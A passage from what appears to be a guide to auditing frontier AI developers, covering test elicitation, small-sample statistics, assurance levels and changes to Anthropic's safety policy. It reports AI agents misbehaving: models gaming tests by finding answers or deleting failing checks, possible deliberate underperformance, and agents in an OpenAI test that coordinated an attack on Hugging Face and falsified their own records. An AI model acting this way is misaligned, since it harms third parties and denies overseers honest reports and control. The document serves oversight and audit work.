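Elicitation can also make a score too high. An evaluator who keeps adjusting the instructions until the score rises has partly fitted them to those particular tasks. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends splitting the tasks into three non-overlapping sets: two to five tasks for exploring, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning the set-up, and 20 to 30 per cent for the final result. With 40 hacking tasks, that could mean three for exploring, 28 for tuning and nine for the result.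 Nine is not many, and NAAIMES treats the percentages as a rule of thumb. With a very large set of tasks, evaluators could tune on a much smaller share. The auditor should be able to tell from the records which tasks the developer used for each purpose.

### Scores that are too high

Contamination means test questions, or very similar material, were in the model's training data. The model may then score higher than it would on unseen tasks. Keeping questions and answers private reduces the risk, and some evaluators now do this on a larger scale. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a voluntary US scheme that tests models on blind data, though NIST cautions against reading too much into the early results.

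A model can also find the answer during the test. NAAIMES lists models that searched for benchmark answers online, removed checks that their work had failed, or used solution files left in the test environment. Cutting off unnecessary internet access and reading transcripts both help. An auditor should know when the tasks became public and be suspicious of a correct answer that the model reached with little work. She could also write a few new tasks of the same kind and see whether the model scores as well on them.

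An inflated score on a hacking test could hold back a harmless model, but that is a safer error than an inflated score on a test of whether a model behaves safely, which would hide a danger.

### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave differently when something in its input suggests that it is being tested, a tendency researchers call evaluation awareness. NAAIMES treats this as a threat to validity because ordinary use is unlikely to contain the same clues. If a model mentions in its transcripts that it seems to be in a test, evaluators should report this and discuss how it may have affected the result. They cannot assume that a model was unaware of the test just because it did not mention one, and there is not yet an established way to measure awareness that a model does not express.

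For the hacking claim, the worry is that a model deliberately scores below its ability although nothing in the set-up prevents it from succeeding. NAAIMES's guidance does not cover this, so auditors have to rely more on judgement. It would be suspicious if a model failed easy tasks while solving harder ones of the same kind, or if it did much worse in the test than when the developer's engineers used it for similar work. Neither pattern is conclusive, because models often have uneven abilities and a faulty tool can produce equally odd results.

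A competent auditor would therefore look for evidence from outside the test, such as records of how staff use the model, and compare it with the score. She must not conclude from an odd transcript that the model held back, or from a clean one that it didn't. If she cannot exclude underperformance, she should say so next to the score in her report, not in an appendix.

### Is the tested model the released one?

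Developers keep changing a model while others test it. Anthropic gave AISI two checkpoints, or saved versions, of Mythos Preview. The April results came from the earlier checkpoint, which could not complete Cooling Tower. By May, the newer one had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. Both went by the same name, but someone who relied on the April report to judge the newer checkpoint would have underestimated what it could do.

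The same saved version can also perform differently depending on how a company runs it. To save money, a provider may store the model's numbers less precisely or limit how much text it can handle at once. NAAIMES asks evaluators to record the model version, the provider and all relevant settings, and to check early that a few results roughly match published scores. An external auditor should also ask the developer for proof that it will release the same version she tested.

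Customers rarely use a model by itself. They use a product that adds tools, filters and connections to other software, and Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues that these additions change how evaluators should test it. A model might fail a hacking task alone but succeed inside a product that lets it search the web and run programs for hours. The auditor has to know whether the developer's claim is about the model or the product.

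All this limits how long a finding stays valid. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when a key one no longer holds. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri et al., 2026) similarly argues that, for AI systems in general, changes to a deployed model or to the data it receives can make earlier evidence outdated. In practice, it is difficult to decide which changes are large enough to require a new test, and the auditor should settle this with the developer before the first update.

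### What ten runs can show

AISI's results on The Last Ones are a good exercise in interpreting small samples. The earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6 of 10, which looks like a doubling.

What the auditor wants to know is the true success rate, the share of attempts that would succeed if AISI could repeat them endlessly under the same conditions. Ten attempts give only a rough idea of it. One way to express the uncertainty is an exact 95% interval, also known as a Clopper-Pearson interval. For three successes, its lower end is the rate at which three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. AISI's counts then give these ranges:

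- 3 of 10 successes: a true rate of about 7% to 65%
- 6 of 10 successes: a true rate of about 26% to 88%

The ranges overlap widely, but overlap alone doesn't show whether the checkpoints differ, so it is better to compare the two results directly. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.37. If the checkpoints were equally able, luck would produce a split at least this uneven about 37% of the time. These runs alone don't show whether the model improved.

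The newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, which gave AISI another reason to regard its results as stronger. The number of steps completed in each run would also be more informative than a pass or fail. The earlier checkpoint completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, which can't be seen from a count of three successes in ten.

Whether the uncertainty matters depends on the claim. If the developer's threshold is that a model *can* take over such a network, one genuine success crosses it, and both checkpoints crossed it. But ten runs of each version are far too few to show that the new one is no more dangerous than the old one.

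Many evaluators use a simpler textbook formula that takes the average and adds a margin on either side. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested this formula on simulated results and found that it works for thousands of questions but usually gives margins that are too narrow for small sets. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. When every run fails, the margin shrinks to zero, so ten failures in ten runs appear to prove that the model never succeeds. The paper also prefers other methods to the exact interval, which tends to be too wide, but for an auditor checking a claim that a model is safe, an interval that is too wide is better than one that is too narrow.

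### What fifty failures rule out

Suppose the developer ran the imagined model 50 times on a network simulation and it failed every time. The auditor wants to know how high the true success rate could still be. If the rate is *p*, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^50. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

The auditor can say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about 5.8%. At a rate of 5.8%, an attacker who could try 20 times would still succeed at least once about 70% of the time. Ten failures without a success would rule out only rates above roughly 26%, while lowering the limit to 1% would take 299 runs without a success. At 100 million tokens per run, 299 runs could use nearly 30 billion tokens.

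The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and have the same chance of success. If one missing program made success impossible in every run, the 50 failures are evidence of a single fault. If the developer ran each of ten tasks five times, results on the same task will tend to be similar, so the auditor will learn less than from 50 independent runs. The calculations from AISI's counts depend on the same assumption.

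Fifty runs on one simulated network also provide little evidence about other networks. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. Each needs its own calculation, and the uncertainty is larger for the wider range. An auditor doesn't need to derive the formulas, but she should notice when a developer calculates the uncertainty for one simulation and then makes a claim about company networks in general.

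### Four days and a capped connection

Few outside auditors could afford hundreds of long runs. France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security has written advice for evaluators who are short of time, computing power, access or expertise. According to the summary in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), evaluators should first work out which decision the test will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. They should then begin with light tests to see whether anything needs more in-depth testing, and state the limitations in the report.

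An auditor with four days and a capped connection to the imagined model could apply this advice directly. She would look for one verified success, which would contradict the developer's claim, because a handful of failures would prove little. She might start with brief trials on several relevant tasks, find the one on which the model gets furthest, and use most of her remaining tokens on a few long runs of that task. This would give a poor estimate of the model's average ability, which the developer's claim does not concern.

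According to AISI, the network's members agreed in February 2026 that evaluators with limited resources should still check the quality of their work, for example by analysing transcripts. Reading ten transcripts takes little time and could reveal that a missing tool spoiled every run. NAAIMES says it remains an open question which practices evaluators should prioritise when they lack the resources for all of them, and whether versions of a test that need fewer resources count as good practice. An auditor therefore has to be able to justify what she leaves out.

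The auditor's conclusion should be no broader than her test. AISI did this well in its April report, where it concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had gained access to them. It did not claim to know whether the model could attack well-defended ones, because the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. The four-day auditor could write that a given version of the model, with a given budget and set of tools, failed six long runs on one simulated network, and that this does not establish that the model falls below the developer's threshold.

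### What every auditor reads and specialists do

Everyone on an audit team should be able to read a test report critically, which means understanding the test's purpose, set-up, number of runs and limits. Designing and running the test is work for specialists.

Cybersecurity tests are often easy to score because a computer can check whether the model gained control of the target machine. The hard part is building a realistic target and keeping the model inside it. The break-ins of summer 2026 showed what can happen when containment fails. Specialists also have to judge how difficult the tasks are. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its shorter tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

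Biosecurity evaluators cannot test a model by letting it cause harm, so they use substitutes. These include questions about laboratory work and uplift studies, which compare people who have a model's help with people who have, for example, only internet search. A generalist can check whether the groups in an uplift study were large enough, but a biologist is needed to notice that every question in a test came from a textbook, when the real obstacle is practical skill that textbooks do not teach.

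| Part of the test | Every auditor can read | A cybersecurity specialist can | A biosecurity specialist can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing tasks | Whether the tasks match the developer's claim | Build a simulated network, or say how an existing one differs from real targets | Judge whether the tasks cover the steps that stop most people |
| Running the test | Whether the report gives the budget, tools, safeguards and version | Keep an agent with hacking tools away from outside systems | Design a fair comparison of people with and without the model's help |
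| Marking | Whether automatic marks agree with human ones | Tell a real break-in from a shortcut through a flaw in the test | Tell a workable answer from a confident wrong one |
| Reporting | Which conclusions the number of runs supports | Explain what active defenders would change | Decide which details are too dangerous to publish |

Deciding what to publish takes judgement. Canada's AI safety institute, whose advice AISI also summarises, wants evaluators to be as open as possible about their aims and methods but to withhold sensitive material, such as test questions on biological or cyber threats, which could help someone misuse a model or contaminate later tests. A generalist could publish dangerous information, or remove so much that other auditors cannot judge the test.

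Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit organisations without the right specialists should subcontract or form consortia, and that a future accreditation scheme should include endorsements for particular specialities. The lead auditor would still have to question the specialists about their reasoning, since she signs the report. If the developer claims that its model gives no serious help with biological weapons and the team cannot find a biologist in time, she should leave that claim out of the audit's scope and say so in the report.

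## What must an auditor know to examine the company?

Suppose the external auditor of the imagined coding model gets a month instead of four days, tests the model well and finds that it cannot take over a company network. Even if her finding is right, readers may still draw a false conclusion about the developer. Its engineers may be using a stronger version internally, or the company may store its models so carelessly that a thief could copy one. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for examining one part of a company, or a simplified picture of it, and treating the result as enough to judge the company's overall risk.

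They describe four forms, each of which could occur at the imagined developer:

- Portfolio blindness means auditing the most visible model and missing a riskier one, such as an internal version with wider permissions than the public product.
- Configuration drift means that the system changes around the model. A week after the audit, the company relaxes a filter or lets the model search the web.
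- Safe parts may not add up to a safe whole. The model refuses to attack a network when a user asks in a chat, but carries out the attack inside a product that breaks it into many small steps.
- Boundary mismatch means that the company protects its public service well and its training systems and stored models badly. A thief who copies the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can run it without any of the safeguards the auditor tested.

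The last form is a practical concern, since at least two frontier AI companies have already lost research-related intellectual property to theft.

The paper proposes auditing the whole company. The lead auditor combines evidence about models and the software around them, computing hardware, and governance, meaning how the company makes decisions and who is responsible for them.

Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who co-wrote the paper, told NPR that widening an evaluation from a model to a system, and then to several interacting agents, adds sources of variance at each step, and that researchers don't yet know how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. These problems are a good reason to distrust any single score for a company's safety. They matter less for much of the evidence an auditor collects, such as the date on an approval or the list of people who can open a file, because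 that evidence doesn't come from testing a model's behaviour.

### Following a release decision through the records

An auditor first needs criteria for judging the company. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) found no consensus on how to perform AI audits, which left auditors to improvise. Two years later, Brundage and colleagues still found no accepted criteria detailed enough for frontier AI. The auditor will usually have to assemble her own from the law, published standards and the developer's safety framework. She should write down what would count as compliance before she examines the company's files, or she may accept whatever the company did.

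Suppose the framework requires the head of safety to see the final results of the hacking tests before anyone approves a release. The auditor starts with the approval and works backwards. If the approval is dated 3 March and the final test report 5 March, either the managers relied on preliminary results or someone reissued the report later. She asks for the earlier version and compares it with the final report.

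An auditor who works backwards from the documents the managers had can't discover a result that never reached them. So she also works forwards, choosing several runs from the raw test logs, including the worst ones, and tracing each into the summary the managers read. If the model broke into the network twice and the summary mentions neither run, she has found an omission that further testing would not have revealed.

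One release may not be typical, particularly if the company knew an audit was coming. A better sample would include a rushed release, a minor update and a case where someone asked for an exception to the rules. If the company says it has never granted an exception, the auditor should look for releases that skipped a step.

### Interviews and incentives

Interviews help an auditor learn how the company actually works, which written records may not show. Asking a tester to describe the last time a test overran its deadline is more useful than asking whether she follows the release policy, because nearly everyone will say they do. The auditor can then separately ask her manager and the person who wanted the release about the same test, and check the three accounts against the calendar and the logs.

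Staff also have to feel able to talk. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three employees, two of whom said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC. OpenAI disputed their account and said the employees had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. One of the dismissed employees said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If staff are afraid to speak, an auditor may hear very little in interviews and mistake that for a lack of problems. She should agree with the company in writing beforehand on what staff may tell her and whether a manager or lawyer will be in the room.

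Brundage and colleagues want auditors to know how a company's documents came about and what incentives their writers had. Knowing the incentives helps an auditor decide how much weight to give each document. If the team that wrote the risk assessment earns a bonus for launching on time, the assessment may still be accurate, but she would want to repeat more of its tests. She could also ask who can delay a release, how often they have done so, and what happened to them afterwards.

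### Security controls and computing use

A security policy might state that only 12 engineers can reach the model's weights. To check this, the auditor can ask for a list, taken directly from the storage system, of the accounts that have access, and have a security tester try to reach the weights from an ordinary employee's account. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems, already do this well. They look for small weaknesses that become serious in combination, which a checklist tends to miss.

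Frontier AI adds some less familiar targets. An attacker could plant harmful examples in the training data. They could also disable or fool the software that monitors the company's own AI agents, as a METR researcher did at Anthropic. A conventional security firm may not think to test either target, so somebody on the team has to connect the firm's work with that of the AI specialists.

Compute accounting means tracking how a company uses its computing power, to check its statements and look for large projects it has not mentioned. Suppose the imagined developer has 100,000 chips and explains 93% of their use over 90 days. Those chips provide 9 million chip-days over that period, so the unexplained 7% is 630,000 chip-days. If the main training stage of the coding model took 5,000 chips for 60 days, or 300,000 chip-days, the unexplained computing power is enough for two more runs of the same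 size.

The gap doesn't prove that anyone trained a secret model. Chips break down, sit idle or wait for repairs, and the company may keep poor records. The auditor has to know which explanations are plausible and what evidence would support each, such as repair tickets or electricity use. Brundage and colleagues consider compute accounting technically difficult, and expect auditors in less extensive audits to take many of the company's figures on trust. An auditor who does this should say so in her report.

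### What to conclude from a missing document

When an auditor asks for a document and doesn't get it, the document may never have existed, someone may have lost it, or the company may be withholding it. If the safety framework required a risk assessment and nobody wrote one, its absence is a finding. A lost file is more a record-keeping problem, and other records may contain the missing information.

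A company's refusal to give access is harder to interpret. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an "adverse inference" when the company doesn't adequately justify its refusal, with a fair process for settling disputes. They cite two financial auditing standards as precedents, but those are milder than the phrase suggests. A financial auditor who can't get enough evidence normally qualifies her opinion or declines to give one, rather than concluding that the missing accounts are false.

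The milder approach seems better for frontier AI as well. A company might refuse to show its training data because of privacy law, or its security plans because a leak would help attackers. The auditor can say that she could not confirm the claim, report the reason the company gave and explain what the missing evidence could have changed. A stronger inference would be fair if the company shares everything that supports its claim and withholds everything that might contradict it.

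### Four levels of assurance and the teams they need

An auditor's time and access limit how much of this work she can do. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to indicate how much confidence an audit can support. They describe their cost figures as loose estimates with very high uncertainty.

| Level | Time and estimated cost | What auditors can examine | What they can still miss |
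|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system through an outside connection; some internal documents; a few key staff | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; hidden systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2: moderate assurance | Several months; $1 million or more | Some of the internal workings of key systems; samples of logs; computing records; safety documents; staff from several departments | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment; undisclosed training |
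| AAL-3: high assurance | Several years; several million dollars a year | The internals of all models; any decision, process or relevant employee; continuous monitoring data | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampering in the hardware supply chain |
| AAL-4: very high assurance | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, with tamper-evident records, hardware tests and unannounced inspections | Entirely new evasion methods; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

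For AAL-1, the paper envisages a single organisation or a small team. The budget also suggests a small team. Three people working for two months at the top salary METR has advertised, $503,000 a year, would cost about $250,000, leaving $50,000 of the lower estimate for computing and everything else. One could run the tests, another could be a specialist in the risk that the developer's claim concerns, and the third would lead the audit, read the documents and interview staff. Because the team has to accept most of what the company says without checking it, the leader must be able to mark every sentence in the draft report that relies on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first audits at this level.

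At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat some of the company's internal tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. A budget of $1 million would pay for six people for about four months at the same salary, with nothing left for other expenses. The team would need an engineer who can work with a model's internals, a security tester, someone experienced in corporate governance and, if the claims require one, a biosafety specialist. It would also need someone good at sampling, because the main weakness of AAL-2 is that auditors assume the parts they sampled are representative. That assumption is unreliable if the developer can predict which releases they will choose.

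The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 its authors thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-year if there was investment in common methods and in ways to protect companies' secrets.

Audits at the first two levels can find mistakes and carelessness but are unlikely to catch fraud. Audits at the third level, AAL-3, try to catch most of it, so they need a different team, one that includes investigators who know how people hide things in records, engineers who can maintain monitoring software for years, specialists in compute accounting, and interpretability researchers, who study how a model works internally. The paper calls for several accredited organisations at this level, with an oversight body that can inspect their work.

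AAL-4 should give confidence even to someone who assumes that the company is trying hard to cheat. It is intended for uses such as verifying an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. The work would require cryptographers, hardware engineers, site inspectors and probably government staff with security clearances. They would work in separate teams that share no tools or suppliers, so that one compromised tool can't distort every team's findings.

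The paper judged neither of the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, feasible in January 2026. It said that large investments might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but that both were uncertain. Its cost estimate for AAL-4 looks low. At METR's top salary, $4 million would pay about eight people for a year, which is hardly enough for several independent teams with their own hardware experts. A government that wanted this level of verification should probably budget much more.

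### How a lead auditor answers for specialists

An audit team has many specialists, so someone has to decide what their evidence means as a whole. In the model Brundage and colleagues propose, the lead auditor coordinates the specialists and is responsible for the scope, assessments, conclusions and report. She needs to know what question each specialist answered, even if she couldn't repeat a biologist's or cryptographer's work herself.

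Suppose a security specialist reports that outsiders can't reach the public version of the coding model without permission, and an AI specialist reports that this version refuses to help with attacks. Both reports are favourable, but neither covers the internal version that hundreds of employees use without safeguards. The lead auditor should notice this gap. Before the work starts, she can list the developer's models, the ways people can reach them and the claims she has to check, then assign each item to someone. If an item is left unassigned, the auditors must either arrange to examine it or disclose that the audit excludes it.

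If a specialist says that a control is effective, the auditor can ask what result would have changed his mind and whether he looked for it. If she can't resolve a disagreement between two specialists, her report should include both views and the reasons for them. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from evaluation organisations and their supporters, asks companies to bring in several expert organisations and encourage them to share where their conclusions differ.

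A lead auditor risks lending her good name to work she doesn't understand. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, citing evidence that personal signatures improved financial audits. They would also let recent employees of frontier developers work as subcontractors on narrow technical tasks when a long ban on such people would leave too few experts. This makes the lead auditor's independent judgement more important, because a former employee may share the company's assumptions without realising it.

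The specialists an auditor needs depend partly on whose harm the audit considers. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) asks for expertise ranging from cybersecurity to mental health. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly designed assessment system could miss the most consequential mechanisms of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than people. According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), a September paper co-written by Bogen, founder of CDT's AI Governance Lab, notes that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights.

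The proposal by Brundage and colleagues partly addresses this concern. It covers emotional dependence on AI and the facilitation of self-harm, as well as misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, but it has no separate category for discrimination. Including experts from every field in every audit would be expensive and often pointless. An audit of a tool that repairs software probably doesn't need a psychologist, but an audit of a chatbot that millions of teenagers confide in does. The lead auditor should choose the experts by looking at who uses the system and whom it could hurt, rather than simply following the developer's list of risks.

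### METR's investigation at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows much of this work in practice. It covered one incident, so it was narrower than a company audit, but the investigators were unusually open about their limits. In July 2026 OpenAI was running a hacking test with agents it had meant to isolate from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on a shared message board and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face.

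Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but OpenAI invited them back twice, so they had six days on site and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

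METR used about $400,000 in free credits to run OpenAI's models for the analysis. That amount alone is within the estimated cost of an entire AAL-1 audit.

The return visits made a considerable difference. For the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search could easily have missed agents that used the message board without attacking anything. The investigators noted this limitation in their draft, and on the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which they already had. They also learned on that visit that a term they had taken for a phase of the agents' project was an agent's name, the kind of mistake an outsider can make even after reading many logs if there is no one to ask.

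To find out how much was still missing, the investigators took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but many transcripts had small gaps, so the collection captured only a little over 90% of that activity. This is a good way to judge how much evidence is missing, and it requires only two sets of records that ought to match.

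Agents had also falsified some of the recorded actions in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Financial auditors are used to managers altering records, but an auditor of AI agents also has to consider whether the agents altered them.

METR could not establish how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. The investigation covered only seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI had requested, and only dates that OpenAI had set. The investigators could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it and barred its own researchers from using it too. They also had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and could only request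 data from it.

Most of these limits were reasonable for six days' work. According to The Decoder, METR had acknowledged before the investigation that fully investigating an incident, including its root causes in training, could take weeks or months. But it would be a mistake to cite the report as evidence that OpenAI's security is now adequate, because the investigators never examined that question.

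### Using AI to examine AI

The three investigators could not have read the material themselves. METR says that many transcripts ran to several million tokens. If the average was 3 million, 1,300 transcripts would contain nearly 3 billion words, about a century of full-time reading. The investigators therefore delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also ran about 5% of the agents in the incident.

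These analysis agents made the investigation possible but also introduced errors. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. For example, when one agent submitted malicious code under a harmless description, the summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A search for falsified actions missed several that the investigators found by other means, so the 7% figure is probably too low.

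METR found no case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis but was not confident that it would have noticed one. This concern is reasonable, because instances of the model had already cooperated with other agents in activity they knew OpenAI did not want. Mistakes are the more immediate problem, though, and even an honest model can make many.

An auditor who uses AI tools should be able to measure how often they fail. She could read a random sample of transcripts herself before seeing the tool's summary, then compare the two. She could also add some transcripts with known problems and count how many the tool finds. If it finds 16 out of 20, she knows that its report of "no further cases" is weak evidence that none remain. A second model from another company would be a useful check on shared bias, although the developer may not let her send confidential data outside the company.

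Auditors also have practical matters to settle in advance. GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards initially interfered with METR's analysis of hacking transcripts, and OpenAI had to give the investigators access to the model without those safeguards. By the final visit, OpenAI had also raised their processing limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. A team that discovers such obstacles on the first morning of a two-day visit may lose much of its time.

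Access arrangements should also keep the auditor's tests hidden from the company, so that nobody can train a model to pass them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which Brundage leads, in which Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts.

### Writing for different readers

*Audit Cards* (2025) points out that even rigorous testing can mislead if it is reported selectively. The auditor should therefore describe the work behind her conclusion. At AAL-1, she could write that three weeks of testing through an outside connection produced no evidence that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, she might add that she repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure on this occasion. She could not write at either level that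 the company is safe. The public has long mistaken financial audits for guarantees against fraud, and AI auditors will probably face the same misunderstanding.

Brundage and colleagues propose different versions of the audit report for different readers. The board, the responsible executives and in some cases regulators would get the full report. Other employees and relevant government bodies could get a lightly redacted version, and the public could get a summary with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. In Illinois, developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish summaries of their compulsory audits from 2028, according to MINT Research.

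Suppose the security tester reached the coding model's weights from an ordinary account. The board needs to know which account, how she did it and what the repair will cost. The public version of the report can omit these details because they would help an attacker, but it should disclose that an important security control failed, whether the company has fixed it and whether the auditor tested the repair. A statement such as "The audit identified opportunities to strengthen access management" would hide the failure, even though it would be true.

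The company should see a draft so that it can correct factual errors, and the auditor should record its objections and her answers. It can be hard to distinguish a correction from pressure. METR let OpenAI redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It also changed some of the emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. The investigators admitted that they had considered whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their substantive conclusions.

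METR told readers at the top of the report that, apart from the removals noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. The private version for OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases, so readers could see which words were the agents' own.

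## What do civil society monitors need to know and do?

A civil society monitor usually sees only the public version of a report like METR's, after the company has removed what it wants to keep private. The rest of her evidence comes from other documents, product tests and interviews. Companies write their policies, system cards and legal filings at different times and for different readers, and comparing them often reveals more than reading any one alone.

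| Task | What the monitor must be able to do | A common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing versions of a safety framework | Find the clause that creates a duty, with its exceptions and definitions, and follow it through every version | Comparing only the summaries |
| Checking a system card against commitments | Turn each promise into a question with a date and a definite answer | Assuming that the company never ran a test the card leaves out |
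| Reading legal filings | Know why the company had to file, and compare amendments line by line | Reading a warning to investors as an admission |
| Testing public products | Choose prompts by a stated method, repeat them, and record the model version | Publishing the one shocking answer out of fifty |
| Collecting accounts from affected people | Interview without leading, obtain consent, and look for supporting records | Using the number of complaints to estimate how common a harm is |
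| Protecting sources | Collect as little identifying detail as possible and know what the law protects | Promising an anonymity that she can't guarantee |
| Explaining findings | Separate what she has shown from what she suspects, in words a non-specialist can check | Writing "unsafe" when she has shown only that evidence is missing |

### The pause commitment before and after February 2026

Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in February 2026. The press treated the change as a retreat, for example in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Monitors should compare the old and new versions of the policy before repeating that claim.

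A monitor needs to take care to get the right texts. Anthropic (2026) lists and dates every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy and offers marked-up comparisons for several of them, but not for version 3.0, which was a comprehensive rewrite, so she has to make that comparison herself. Independent copies are useful in case a company changes a file without notice, but she should quote from the original because copies can contain errors. For example, ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an archived copy of an earlier version, has "on-state adversaries" where Anthropic's version 2.2 has "non-state adversaries".

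Next she has to find the sentence that creates the duty. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it is in a section on models that need a stronger level of protection, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), than the company can immediately provide. ASL-3 security should stop most attackers from stealing a model's weights, though not states that specifically target the company. If a model in training turns out to be at least as capable as the one that needs this security, Anthropic "will pause training" until the security is in place and sufficient.

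A footnote near the end of the policy qualifies that clear promise. If another developer passes, or is about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) no longer contains the general promise, but an appendix has two narrower ones that use the word "delay". Both concern "highly capable" models, currently defined as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

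| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must stop | A model needs ASL-3 security that Anthropic has not yet achieved | Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or all competitors with such models can show strong safety measures |
| What it must do | Pause training of models at least as capable | Delay development and deployment as needed |
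| When it may resume | Once the security is in place and sufficient | Once it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead; in the second case, once it matches its competitors' safety |
| If a competitor is careless | It may lower its requirements | It has no duty to delay, unless it has a clear lead |

The most important difference is what happens when Anthropic is unsure about its competitors. Under version 2.2, the pause stood unless the company found that a competitor had gone ahead without equivalent safeguards. Under version 3.0, development continues unless the company has "clear evidence" that it leads or "strong evidence" that all the relevant competitors are careful. Anthropic concedes in the same appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether either is true, so a duty to delay will probably arise rarely.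 A monitor can establish all this without knowing how a language model works.

She would still miss an earlier change if she compared only these two versions. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, traced the exception to the original 2023 policy, where it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic widened it in the second version. The commitment therefore weakened in two steps, the first of which got much less attention.

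The monitor also has to notice what the old promise left open. Its detailed wording covered ASL-3, which Anthropic had already put in place by February 2026. The next level, ASL-4, would have mattered more for future models, but Anthropic had never clearly defined it, so nobody outside the company could have said exactly which missing safeguard would trigger the next pause.

"Anthropic dropped its pause commitment" is a fair headline. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, called the move away from implied unilateral commitments to pause its biggest change. "Anthropic will no longer pause" would be wrong, since the conditional promises remain. In version 3.1, Anthropic also clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. A monitor should give this clarification little weight, because it doesn't commit Anthropic to pausing.

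### What only an insider could establish

None of this shows whether Anthropic would have kept the old promise, though Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely. Someone would need the capability measurements from past training runs, the record of who saw them, and the discussions that followed to find out. In version 3.0 Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, where a careful developer pauses and careless ones overtake it, had not yet arisen. The monitor can quote this but can't verify it. She also can't tell whether the company believes it has a lead, although the duty to delay may depend on that belief.

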